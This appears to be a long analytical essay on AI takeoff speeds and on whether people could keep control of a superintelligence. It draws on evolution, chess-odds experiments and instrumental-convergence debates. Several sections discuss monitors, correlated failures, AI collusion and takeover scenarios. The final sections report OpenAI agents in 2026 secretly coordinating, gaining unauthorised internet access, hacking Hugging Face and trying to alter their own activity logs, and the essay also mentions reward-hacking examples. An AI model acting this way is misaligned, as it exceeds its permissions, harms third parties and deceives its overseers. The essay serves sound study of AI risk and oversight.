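Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the fullest version of the argument. He finds no sign that evolution ran into diminishing returns, with each gain in intelligence taking much longer than the one before. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a brain little bigger than a chimpanzee's, from *Homo erectus*, which made hand axes, and only about 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from us. Yudkowsky concedes that these are just three named points in the fossil record and that it is hard to say how much intelligence each step added. But he thinks the tools, campfires and brain sizes suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress.

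His second argument starts from the energy the human brain uses, about 20% of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with less energy. If extra thinking were of little use, the species should evolve a smaller brain and use the saved energy for something else, such as its immune system. Our ancestors' brains instead became three or four times as large, so Yudkowsky concludes that better wiring made extra brain tissue more valuable. In *New report*, a post announcing the paper, he adds that this growth isn't direct evidence of how much intelligence a larger brain adds.

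The mathematics of natural selection also limits how fast returns could have fallen. Suppose a mutation raises its carriers' reproductive success by a proportion s in a population of N individuals. It has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone, which takes roughly

2 ln(N)/s

generations. The table assumes a population of 500,000 and generations of 25 years.

| Advantage (s) | Chance of spreading | Generations needed | Years |
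|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 220,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2.2 million |

If each improvement to the brain had been far less valuable than the last, nearly all the improvements would have died out by chance, and the rest would have taken a very long time to spread. The brain's evolution would have almost stopped, but it didn't. However, a small gain in intelligence may have brought a large gain in reproduction, for example if everyone wanted to mate with whoever seemed cleverest. The gains in intelligence could then have shrunk without slowing evolution much. Yudkowsky accepts that this may have happened to some extent.

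Evolution might also have been lucky. Perhaps intelligence almost never evolves, and we know of one success because the planets where it failed have nobody to notice. Yudkowsky answers with an example. Many people each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock usually takes longer than that. The few who succeed will, on average, have spent as long on a lock that normally takes ten hours as on one that normally takes a hundred. Extremely unlikely steps in the history of life should likewise be spread fairly evenly over billions of years. The five million years from *Australopithecus* to us are too short to have included such a step, although one could have happened earlier.

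### From evolution to engineering

So there is reasonable evidence that evolution did not slow down on the way to the human brain, but Yudkowsky's claims about AI are inferences. He expects the task to be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, because engineers can plan ahead. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, for example, because few of the intermediate stages would be useful. He imagines that people take 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*. He would be astonished if they needed another 90 years to reach the human level, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structure.

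AI has not followed the path from apes to humans. Today's models write programs and solve hard mathematics problems, while robots lag behind at physical tasks any ape can do. Developers never built anything like *Homo erectus*, so the time evolution took to get from one ancestral species to the next is a poor guide to how soon one AI model will follow another.

Natural selection improved brains from outside, but a self-improving AI would do the work itself and get faster as it got better. Yudkowsky expects this feedback to make the system either get stuck early or race ahead, with little in between. The outcome depends on whether r is above 1, meaning that the system's growing ability outweighs the growing difficulty of further improvements. The fossils give some reason to think the difficulty doesn't rise sharply near the human level, but they can't be used to estimate r because nobody knows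 how to convert generations of mutation into hours of research.

### A by-product of selection for something else

Christiano replies in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" that evolution was not selecting for the abilities that made humans powerful. A chimpanzee gains little from a talent for science or technology, so even if a few simple changes would have made apes much better at both, those changes might never have spread. Natural selection doesn't favor a trait because it will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who barely benefit from passing on what they know, although shared knowledge gives a whole group an enormous advantage.

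Christiano argues that human abilities seemed to appear suddenly because evolution had been improving something else. AI developers try to make useful systems from the start, so he expects usefulness to rise much more smoothly, with each system doing somewhat more than the last.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, examines this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He asks why chimpanzees have so little culture and gives rough odds for the main explanation:

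- 45% that culture would have helped chimpanzees but evolution did not select for it directly
- 40% that culture is of little use to an animal without better general and social skills
- 15% that cultural skills are too complex for an animal without those other skills to acquire

Christiano's argument works only if evolution missed something useful. If culture instead depends on other skills, which Ngo thinks is slightly more likely, AI might also gain an important ability quickly once it had the skills it depends on, even if developers had wanted that ability for years.

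A simple calculation shows how this could happen. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, it takes an average of

1/(1 − p)

attempts before somebody gets it wrong. That is 10 attempts if p is 90%, 20 if it is 95% and 100 if it is 99%. Steady improvements in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more useful quite abruptly. The same formula applies to an AI agent that works through a long task and fails at its first mistake. Raising its reliability from 99% to 99.9% per step would let it get ten times as far.

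Developers could also overlook a simple improvement for a long time, as evolution did. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)...?*, a reply to Ngo, says the real question is whether this could happen, because humans could hardly have evolved if no simple changes had been available. Ngo gives only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue all simple but powerful changes to AI. He points out that researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, their 1969 book on an early type of neural network. Companies now search much harder, which makes a long oversight less likely, but they still understand little of what happens inside their models.

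Ngo also mentions a good reason to side with Christiano. People can fill in for whatever an AI can't do, so an AI with large gaps in its abilities is already valuable, whereas a wild animal has to do everything for itself. He says writing the post moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

### Chain reactions

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in writing in 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that slightly worse systems would come before a very powerful one, but he denied that they would have nearly as much effect. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but less than 10% of our effect on the world. He made the same point about business, saying that no earlier company had both 95% of Amazon's ideas and 10% of its value. The business example is weaker, because customers choose whichever shop is slightly better, so a rival can end up worthless even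 if its technology was nearly as good.

The nuclear chain reaction, which he had already used against Hanson, is a more helpful comparison. Each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to k new ones on average. If k is below 1, a single neutron produces a chain of

1/(1 − k)

neutrons in total. That is 10 if k is 0.9 and 1,000 if it is 0.999. If k is 1.001, the number keeps growing until something stops it. Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942 by stacking bricks of uranium and graphite, and Fermi calculated that it would cross this threshold between the 56th and 57th layers. The 57th layer was nothing special. An AI slightly better than the last at improving itself might likewise turn a fading process into a growing one.

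But crossing the threshold did not make Fermi's reactor explode. By Yudkowsky's figures, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If k had been 1.0006 from the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Long training runs could slow the feedback in AI development in the same way.

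Christiano's view also allows for acceleration. In the discussion he imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, doubling it again after another six months, and again after three more. He expected AI to be contributing about as much as human researchers when it overtook them, and thought its impact might then take around a year to double, rather than weeks. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

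Some of their predictions can now be checked. Christiano predicted that poor coding assistants would be followed by slightly better ones, which would greatly speed up programming before anything catastrophic happened. Coding assistants have improved in roughly that way and now write most of the code at the companies that build them.

Yudkowsky did better on mathematics. He gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. This is some evidence that Christiano underestimated the pace of progress, but it does little to support a sudden leap, because a DeepMind system had missed gold by one point the year before.

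### Was culture a one-off?

Nate Soares gave the argument a new form in 2022. He predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities would at some point start to work well in all kinds of new areas, while its good behaviour would not carry over. He compared this to human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. Their intelligence also worked for physics and engineering, but they used it to invent contraception, which lets them avoid having descendants.

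The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Natural selection changes a species only from one generation to the next, while a brain learns all the time. A brain that adjusted itself only twice a second would still make more than a billion adjustments in 20 years. Before culture, nearly all of that learning disappeared when the animal died, because genes can't pass it on. Culture let learning pass between generations, so knowledge began to build up at the speed of learning rather than evolution.

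Pope thinks this explains why human abilities grew so quickly. AI training has no similar limit to remove, because each adjustment changes the model's weights directly and later adjustments build on it. He accepts that takeoff could still be fast for other reasons, such as AI doing AI research.

Yudkowsky had considered a similar objection in 2013. He agreed that language and writing might have brought a one-time gain, but he doubted that people had already got most of the benefit. They share knowledge slowly and can't copy a skill from one brain to another, so they might be 1% of the way past the threshold rather than 99%. He admitted that the first 1% might matter more than the other 99%.

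Pope's argument seems right about training, but what one copy of a model learns on a job doesn't yet reach the other copies automatically. If developers found a cheap way for every copy to learn from every job, progress might speed up abruptly. The jump would probably be smaller than the one from apes to humans, because companies already train models on much of what humanity has written and on earlier models' work.

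Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, answered Pope in a 2025 review of the dispute. He emphasised that people got from stone tools to nuclear weapons by working things out for themselves, without a new brain design or a teacher who knew the answers. Language models have learned mostly from what people already know. An AI that could keep learning on its own, as humanity did, might go much further without developers changing its design.

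This is a good reason not to assume that future systems will develop as today's have. It doesn't show that the change would be sudden, since humanity needed thousands of years and a machine would still have to wait for some experiments to finish. The speed of the change also doesn't settle whether good behaviour would carry over, so Soares could be right about that even if ability rose smoothly.

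### How often do other technologies jump?

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends, including the size of ships, the length of bridges and the power of explosives. For each trend, the project compared new advances with the earlier rate of progress. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and a new machine beat it by 150 units, that would count as a jump of 150 years.

In 2020, AI Impacts listed ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once on at least one measure. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and a superconductor discovered in the 1980s. About a third of the trends it studied contained at least one such jump.

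A third is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends after people had suggested them as examples of sudden progress. Several trends also cover centuries, so a large jump was unlikely in any particular year. Some of the jumps had little immediate effect. For example, the first transatlantic cable, laid in 1858, stopped working within weeks. The study therefore suggests that large jumps are unusual but not rare enough to dismiss.

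Ngo doubts that AI is much like these other technologies, because the compute available for it has grown so quickly. If new ideas help more when there is more compute to use them, a breakthrough that arrives ten years late will bring a bigger jump than it would have on time. He suggests comparing AI with fields that depend directly on another resource that is rapidly getting cheaper, such as DNA sequencing.

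### What steady progress can hide

The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by around 15 points a year since 2024, with no sudden leap. This supports Christiano on one important point, that AI has become useful gradually rather than jumping from a chimpanzee's level of usefulness to a scientist's. Companies have released a long series of systems in between, and people found many of them useful.

But steady growth in an index doesn't rule out a later jump. Our ancestors' brains also grew fairly steadily, and three million years of skull measurements would have given no sign that farming or spaceflight was coming. AI's test scores could keep rising at the usual rate while its practical effect changed abruptly, for example when it no longer needed people to finish a research project. To anticipate such a change, companies would have to measure how strongly AI's improvements feed back into AI research,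 as Fermi measured the neutrons in his reactor.

The step from apes to humans shows that modest changes to a mind can eventually have enormous effects, and it gives no sign of a barrier at or just below the human level. That is a good reason to doubt anyone who is certain that AI will advance only in small steps. It is much weaker evidence that AI will leap ahead in weeks or months, because the changes to the brain took millions of years and most of the dramatic results came long after the brain had reached its present size.

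## Where does the comparison fail as a guide to who would be in control?

People would have advantages against a superintelligence that gorillas never had against people. They would have built it, could see the danger coming, and would at first own nearly everything it needed. Critics think differences like these make gorillas a poor guide to who would end up in control. Of the six differences discussed below, some would protect people much better than others.

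### Gorillas did not make us

Gorillas had no influence over what humans would be like, but AI companies choose what a model learns from, reward the behaviour they want, test the result, and can delete it and start again. In a 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control", Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that this gives developers far more influence over an AI than parents have over a child. Developers can read and change every number inside the network, and they can repeat a test as often as they like on identical copies.

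But developers still understand little of what those numbers do and may reward something other than the behaviour they want. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a program that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but it also came to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

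Testing easily exposes failures like these, but it would work much less well on a system that could tell when it was being tested and behaved well only then.

Thorstad thinks such examples prove little about advanced AI, because the programs were very simple. He argues that a model trained on most of what people have written can interpret instructions as people mean them. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

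He is probably right that better models will misunderstand us less. But a model's answer in a conversation shows only that it knows what people find acceptable, and it could still act differently. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during tests in 2026, even though they could surely have explained why that was wrong.

So people have an advantage here, but it protects them only if they can tell whether the training has worked while they can still correct it.

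### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with the desire for power. In his view, humans have both because their ancestors competed for food, mates and status, but an engineer can build the intelligence without the desire. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that AI has no instinct to dominate because it never had to survive natural selection.

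Supporters of the comparison can accept all of this, because their argument doesn't depend on instincts. In a 2008 paper, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot designed only to play chess. Unless its designers were careful, it would resist being switched off, because it couldn't play chess while off. It would also try to get more computers, because they would help it play better. Bostrom later listed five instrumental goals that would help with almost any aim: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources.

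Most of the harm people have done to gorillas also came from pursuing other aims.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Several philosophers have recently disputed the step from "power would be useful" to "the machine will seek power". Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. If a machine's only aim is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, taking over the world first would delay the milk.

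Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational machine would do if we knew nothing about its desires and treated them as random. In a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. Over a series of choices, he finds that it is slightly biased towards leaving less to chance, protecting its present desires, and choosing acts that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement.

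An invented example illustrates the bias towards more choices. Suppose a machine can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then pick any of nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it has a 90% chance of staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general version in 2021 and concluded that most possible sets of rewards favour avoiding shutdown.

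Thorstad replies by replacing the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can never leave. If Dreamland offers 90 states and the outside world still offers nine, the same reasoning implies that about 91% of machines (90 out of 99) would prefer a state in Dreamland and go there. If that is true, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it is false, because a sensible machine would see that the dreams are all much the same, then counting outcomes is also a poor way to predict whether machines would avoid shutdown.

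His more important objection is about degree. Nearly everyone finds money useful, but few people rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, because they also care about things they would have to sacrifice. The argument holds only if an AI cares so little about people that it would accept their ruin to gain power.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers both critics and finds some truth in the original claim. In his model, power is useful for most randomly chosen goals. But we often can't say which of two options gives more power without knowing what the machine wants. A chemistry laboratory and a newspaper, for example, give their owners different kinds of power. The options are much easier to rank if one gives almost absolute power, because a machine that could bring about nearly any outcome could bring about the one it most wants.

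So instrumental goals don't help us much in predicting how an ordinary AI assistant will behave. They are more useful for predicting the behavior of a system with a good chance of taking over, which is the system step 4 of the argument describes. Tarsney adds that he isn't sure how hard it will be to train undesirable tendencies out of AI.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine would protect its goals. Gallow finds a bias towards doing so. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require it, because a machine that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue it. This argument offers developers little reassurance, since a machine that plans ahead using its present goals may well protect them, even if dropping them would be no less rational.

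Pinker and LeCun are therefore right that an intelligent machine doesn't have to want to dominate, and the critics are right that rationality alone doesn't make a machine dangerous. The danger depends on what the machine wants and how much it cares about everyone else, and therefore on whether developers can train it properly.

### Could people understand a superintelligence and bargain with it?

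A gorilla will never understand why loggers come to its forest, but the physicist David Deutsch thinks people could never be in that position with an AI. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be explained. A general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and he thinks human understanding is universal in a similar way. Notebooks and computers can add to our memory and speed. On this view, a superintelligence might think much faster than we do, but we could eventually understand any idea it had.

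Nobody has proved that people could understand every explanation a machine might produce, and even if they could, speed might matter more. Suppose a machine produces one new explanation a minute and an expert needs a year to understand each one. A single day's output would keep 1,440 experts busy for a year. People could understand any of the machine's plans but would find out about most of them too late.

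People can set limits on a superintelligent machine before it exists, provided they agree on the limits and enforce them. This advantage doesn't depend on matching the machine's abilities. Gorillas lacked it because they couldn't have known what the first humans would lead to, whereas people have been discussing superintelligence since at least the 1950s.

People could also offer a superintelligence a bargain. A common answer is that it would no more trade with us than we trade with ants, but Grace (2023), who founded AI Impacts, thinks ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, looking for leaks in walls, or just leaving our kitchens. By her estimate, about five dollars' worth of sugar a day would pay a colony of a million ants, which could keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs. People can't get most of these services by force,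 and they don't trade for them because they have no way to tell ants about the offer.

AI systems can talk to us, so communication wouldn't be an obstacle. Grace adds that two sides can bargain without sharing every concept. For example, we would gain a lot if we could just tell ants, "go over there and we won't kill you".

She concedes that machines may eventually be able to do everything people can, and then we would have less to offer than ants do now. Trade can still benefit both sides when one is better at everything, but the weaker side may earn very little. If a machine can do an hour of human work for ten cents, nobody who can use the machine will pay a person more than that. Horses could follow instructions and did valuable work for thousands of years, until engines replaced them. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee note that the United States had more than 21 million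 horses and mules in 1900 but 3 million by 1960.

Communication also makes threats possible. People who could talk to one another have often enslaved one another instead of trading. Bargaining would therefore help most early on, while the machine still needed something that only willing people could provide.

### Babies, cuckoos and parasites

The weaker side sometimes gets its way without bargaining or even understanding what it is doing. A newborn baby can make its parents get up five times a night by crying. Parents who ignored crying babies left fewer descendants, so natural selection made the sound very hard to ignore.

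Cuckoos exploit the same kind of instinct. A cuckoo chick hatches in a reed warbler's nest, pushes out the warblers' eggs, and calls so fast that it sounds like a whole brood. The warblers keep feeding it even when it is several times their size. The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma* has no brain, but rats that carry it lose some of their fear of cats, the only animals in which it can reproduce sexually.

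In each case, evolution fitted the signal or chemical to the stronger animal's nervous system over an enormous number of generations. The stronger animal also can't change its own instincts. People have no such history with AI, but they can train the stronger party's responses directly, which no baby or parasite can do.

Hinton's comparison with a mother and her baby is part of a proposal of this kind. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his talk at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Hinton said that any smart AI agent would soon try to stay alive and gain more control, and he doesn't think people can keep such systems down by force. Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* quotes him at the same conference comparing AI to an adult who works for a playground full of three-year-olds and would soon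 get round them. Hinton therefore wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts", because a mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

Hinton wants developers to give AI good motives, but Entrepreneur reports that he doesn't know how to do this technically. LeCun responded that he had long proposed something similar, with empathy and obedience to people built into the machine's design. The two still disagree about whether AI would seek power by default.

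Hinton also expects that most of these AI mothers wouldn't want to lose their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. Gallow's result gives this some support, since it suggests that a rational machine tends to protect the desires it has. But if developers gave an AI a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people, the same tendency might make it resist correction.

Even if the proposal worked, it would give people only limited control. A baby can get food and comfort from its parents, but they decide where it lives and what happens to it. The comparison with mothers shows that people could be safe with something far more intelligent than they are, but not that they would be in charge. Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, disagreed with Hinton that week and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

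### Chess without a queen

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared a war between humanity and a superintelligent AI to a chess game between an amateur and a grandmaster. The details are unpredictable, but the amateur will lose. This comparison assumes that both sides start with equal pieces. Strong players often give weaker ones "odds" by starting without a piece, so chess can also show how large a gap in skill extra pieces can make up for.

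In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. He puts his own Elo rating at about 1100 and estimates that he would win about one in 1.3 million games with equal pieces. When Stockfish started without its queen, he won nine games out of ten.

He tried to avoid bad blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points, he started with 39 points against 30, a 30% advantage. After both sides had lost their bishops and knights, he had 27 against 18, a 50% advantage, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

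Even with Stockfish missing a rook, he lost about 20 games before he managed a draw, and needed another 30 to get a win. A rook starts in the corner and is most useful late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

The same handicaps help a person much less against a program that accounts for human mistakes. Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, so its method does little to favor setting traps for a human. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs versions of another program, Leela, whose developers adapted it for playing with missing pieces. He estimates that a person has to be close to International Master level, with a rating well above 2000, to break even in fast games against Leela without its queen.

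Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a stricter test, with supervised games, prize money and 90 minutes for each player. Leela played without a rook and moved at blitz speed, in up to a dozen games at once on one home computer. It won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. The table counts a draw as half a point.

| Program and handicap | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
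| Stockfish without a queen | One amateur, about 1100 | Amateur won about 90% |
| Stockfish without two bishops | The same amateur | Amateur won about 50% |
| Stockfish without a rook | The same amateur | Amateur won about 2% |
| Leela without a rook, long games | Club players and masters, average 2166 | Leela scored 71% |
| Leela without a rook, blitz | Top-50 grandmasters, average 2714 | Leela scored 75% |

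Every human who won in Jerusalem had an accuracy score of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish. Players who were right more than 90% of the time still sometimes lost, because Leela kept the position complicated until they missed something.

People did much better against Leela when they had more time. Kaufman estimates that when Leela starts without a rook, people play about 600 Elo points better in long games than in blitz, which is enough to turn an even contest into expected odds of about 32 to one. He thinks that in long games a player rated about 2400 could match Leela when it starts without a rook, and a player rated about 2600 could match it when it starts without a knight.

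Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports an even more lopsided contest. Leela started without its queen, and its opponent started without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games. With three minutes per player, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Kaufman then gave players an extra second per move, and grandmaster Jeffery Xiong eventually won the prize by 20 points to 14. Xiong had practised a lot against similar programs, though he lost more games than he won on his first day. Nobody else broke even at that speed.

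Casual online results may make Leela look better than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a forum post, suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, and that many try to play as fast as Leela does and make more mistakes. The prize events avoid part of this problem, and Leela still did extremely well in them.

### From chess to power

titotal concludes that people could beat a much more intelligent AI if they had enough of an advantage in resources. If they discovered a dangerous AI early, it might face all the world's armed forces while it still depended on people for its electricity and computers. Some of his readers replied that a clever machine wouldn't let anyone discover the contest until it had already won. Finding out whether it is lying is itself a test of intelligence.

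In chess, the pieces are also fixed at the start and visible to both players. An AI could earn money, copy itself or persuade people to help it, and companies might give it more access because it was useful. The chess results support titotal's main point that greater skill doesn't guarantee victory. They also show that people can waste an enormous advantage if they have to hurry, lack practice or face an opponent that understands their weaknesses.

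In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that we should worry about power, the ability to change one's surroundings, more than intelligence. They say people became powerful through technology rather than better brains, and will be able to use AI too. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, where biology limits people so much that AI can far outperform them. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

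They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, just as factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. That would leave time for ordinary safeguards, such as giving a system only the permissions it needs, monitoring it, and cutting it off automatically when something goes wrong.

In a July 2025 reply for the AI Futures Project, the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the claim that adoption is slow. Doctors and officials, for example, started using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. He also doubts that such safeguards would be enough if the AI had the wrong aims.

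In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues tested GPT-4's persuasiveness in online debates, sometimes giving it a few personal details about its opponent. When GPT-4 had those details, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. However, the human debaters were ordinary volunteers rather than trained persuaders, and people give up much less by agreeing with a debater than by acting against their own interests.

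Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a highly intelligent machine with no access to anything has little power. But an AI wouldn't need to be far better than people at everything, because thousands of tireless copies that were slightly better could still gain a lot of power. It also wouldn't have to take power by force if companies kept handing it over to save money. Keeping control therefore depends on what access people give AI well before any contest with it begins.

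### Many machines, some of them on our side

People could have many AI systems and use some of them to watch and restrain the others, whereas gorillas could not ask a friendly superhuman for help. The engineer Eric Drexler developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he expects advanced AI to be many separate services rather than a single agent with one aim. He thinks dangerous cooperation between these services would be fairly easy to prevent if they differed enough and had only limited information. titotal suggests that people might defeat a more intelligent AI with the help of a less intelligent but more controllable one.

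How well this works depends on whether the systems fail independently. Suppose five AI monitors check every action of another system, and each misses 10% of dangerous ones. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss only one dangerous action in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they all miss one in ten, the same as a single monitor. Even with five different models, if there is a 5% chance that they all share a particular weakness, an attack that exploits it has at least a 5% chance of getting through.

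Leading AI models quite likely share weaknesses, because a few companies supply most of them and train them on similar data. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. A fault that would otherwise affect one bank or power company could then affect many at once.

The systems might also cooperate with one another instead of with us. Agents in OpenAI's 2026 tests found unexpected ways to communicate and coordinate without being asked. Copies of the same model might find this particularly easy, because they share the same aims and can predict each other's actions. But AI systems with different aims would have reasons to distrust one another, and some might gain more by reporting a plot than by joining it.

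Gorillas have some human allies, such as the guards and vets in the Virunga Mountains, but they are safe only as long as those allies remain willing and strong enough to protect them. Friendly AI systems could similarly save people from hostile ones and still leave AI in control. To stay in charge, people would need AI systems that continued to accept their orders, including orders to shut down.

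The table shows how much of each difference survives the replies.

| Difference from the gorillas' position | Who raises it | Best reply | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build, train and test AI | Belrose and Pope | Developers don't fully understand what training produces | A big advantage if they find bad aims in time |
| AI has no evolved urge to dominate | Pinker, LeCun | Power helps with most aims (Omohundro, Bostrom) | Rationality alone isn't dangerous, but careless aims could be (Gallow, Thorstad) |
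| People can understand, foresee and bargain | Deutsch, Grace | AI may act too fast and stop needing people | A chance to set limits and make bargains early |
| Weaker beings can steer stronger ones | Hinton | Evolution built those instincts, and nobody knows how to build them into AI | Possible safety, but not control |
| Skill is not power | titotal, Narayanan and Kapoor | AI can exploit mistakes and gain resources | A strong defence while people limit its access |
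| There would be many AI systems | Drexler | They might fail together or cooperate | Useful help if they are independent and obey people |

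## Could people still stop it once it was under way?

The advantages that people have over gorillas are no help unless somebody uses them in time. When people call self-improving AI "impossible to stop", they could mean any of three things:

- Nobody who could intervene notices the acceleration until it is too late.
- People notice it, but each company or country keeps going for fear that a rival will win.
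- People try to stop it, and the AI prevents them.

An acceleration could go unnoticed if it were fast and happened in private. A race needs only rivals who don't trust one another, and it could end badly even if every machine obeyed every order. To prevent people from stopping it, an AI would need aims that conflict with theirs and a way to keep running without their consent. Much of the public argument is about an AI that resists being stopped, but most of the evidence from 2026 is about companies that noticed problems late and found it costly to slow down.

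### Would anyone notice?

AI companies use new models in their own research before releasing them. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could therefore take over much of AI R&D without outsiders knowing. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report a standard set of figures to officials and independent auditors. These include the figures on spending, algorithms and AI's share of the work that Cunningham and colleagues want published, and how much experiments and training runs slow research down. To show whether people are still in control, companies would also report how they decide to give AI a bigger role, which important research decisions it influences, who oversees it, and what has gone wrong.

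Laws in California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework and test results for their leading models, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. But Chan and colleagues find that existing rules, including the European Union's code of practice, either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which figures to report. A company could probably obey all of them without having to tell anyone that its research had sped up tenfold.

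Some companies have gone further voluntarily. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to the company. Under the plan described in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), they would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Bank regulators sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. The evaluators had started by November. OpenAI has its own version, though the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, calls its evaluators only "somewhat embedded".

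Outside access has already been useful. In October, METR and the research group Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

OpenAI has also published a record of how much its models have improved at predicting text in the first phase of training. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI asked other companies to do the same and proposed using the measure to limit the pace of AI. The measure is close to one of the figures that Chan and colleagues want, but it leaves out gains from later training and tools.

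Even with more information, people could easily miss a serious warning among many other incidents. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something an outside evaluator would consider a problem. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

### How OpenAI found out about the Hugging Face attack

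The clearest test of whether a company notices what its own systems are doing came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI meant about 1,200 agents to work separately, but an investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the reports, the agents also gained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. About 700 of them joined the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, which the company did not name.

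The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not realize until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them and, by its own account, stopped using its most advanced models in research clusters for work that could involve running code.

Nine days passed between the start of the attack and its discovery, and the victim knew about it before the company responsible did. If AI research were ten times faster than it is now, it would make as much progress in those nine days as it now makes in three months.

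Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes some of the earlier signs of trouble, and OpenAI admits in its technical report that, with hindsight, they could have led to an earlier response.

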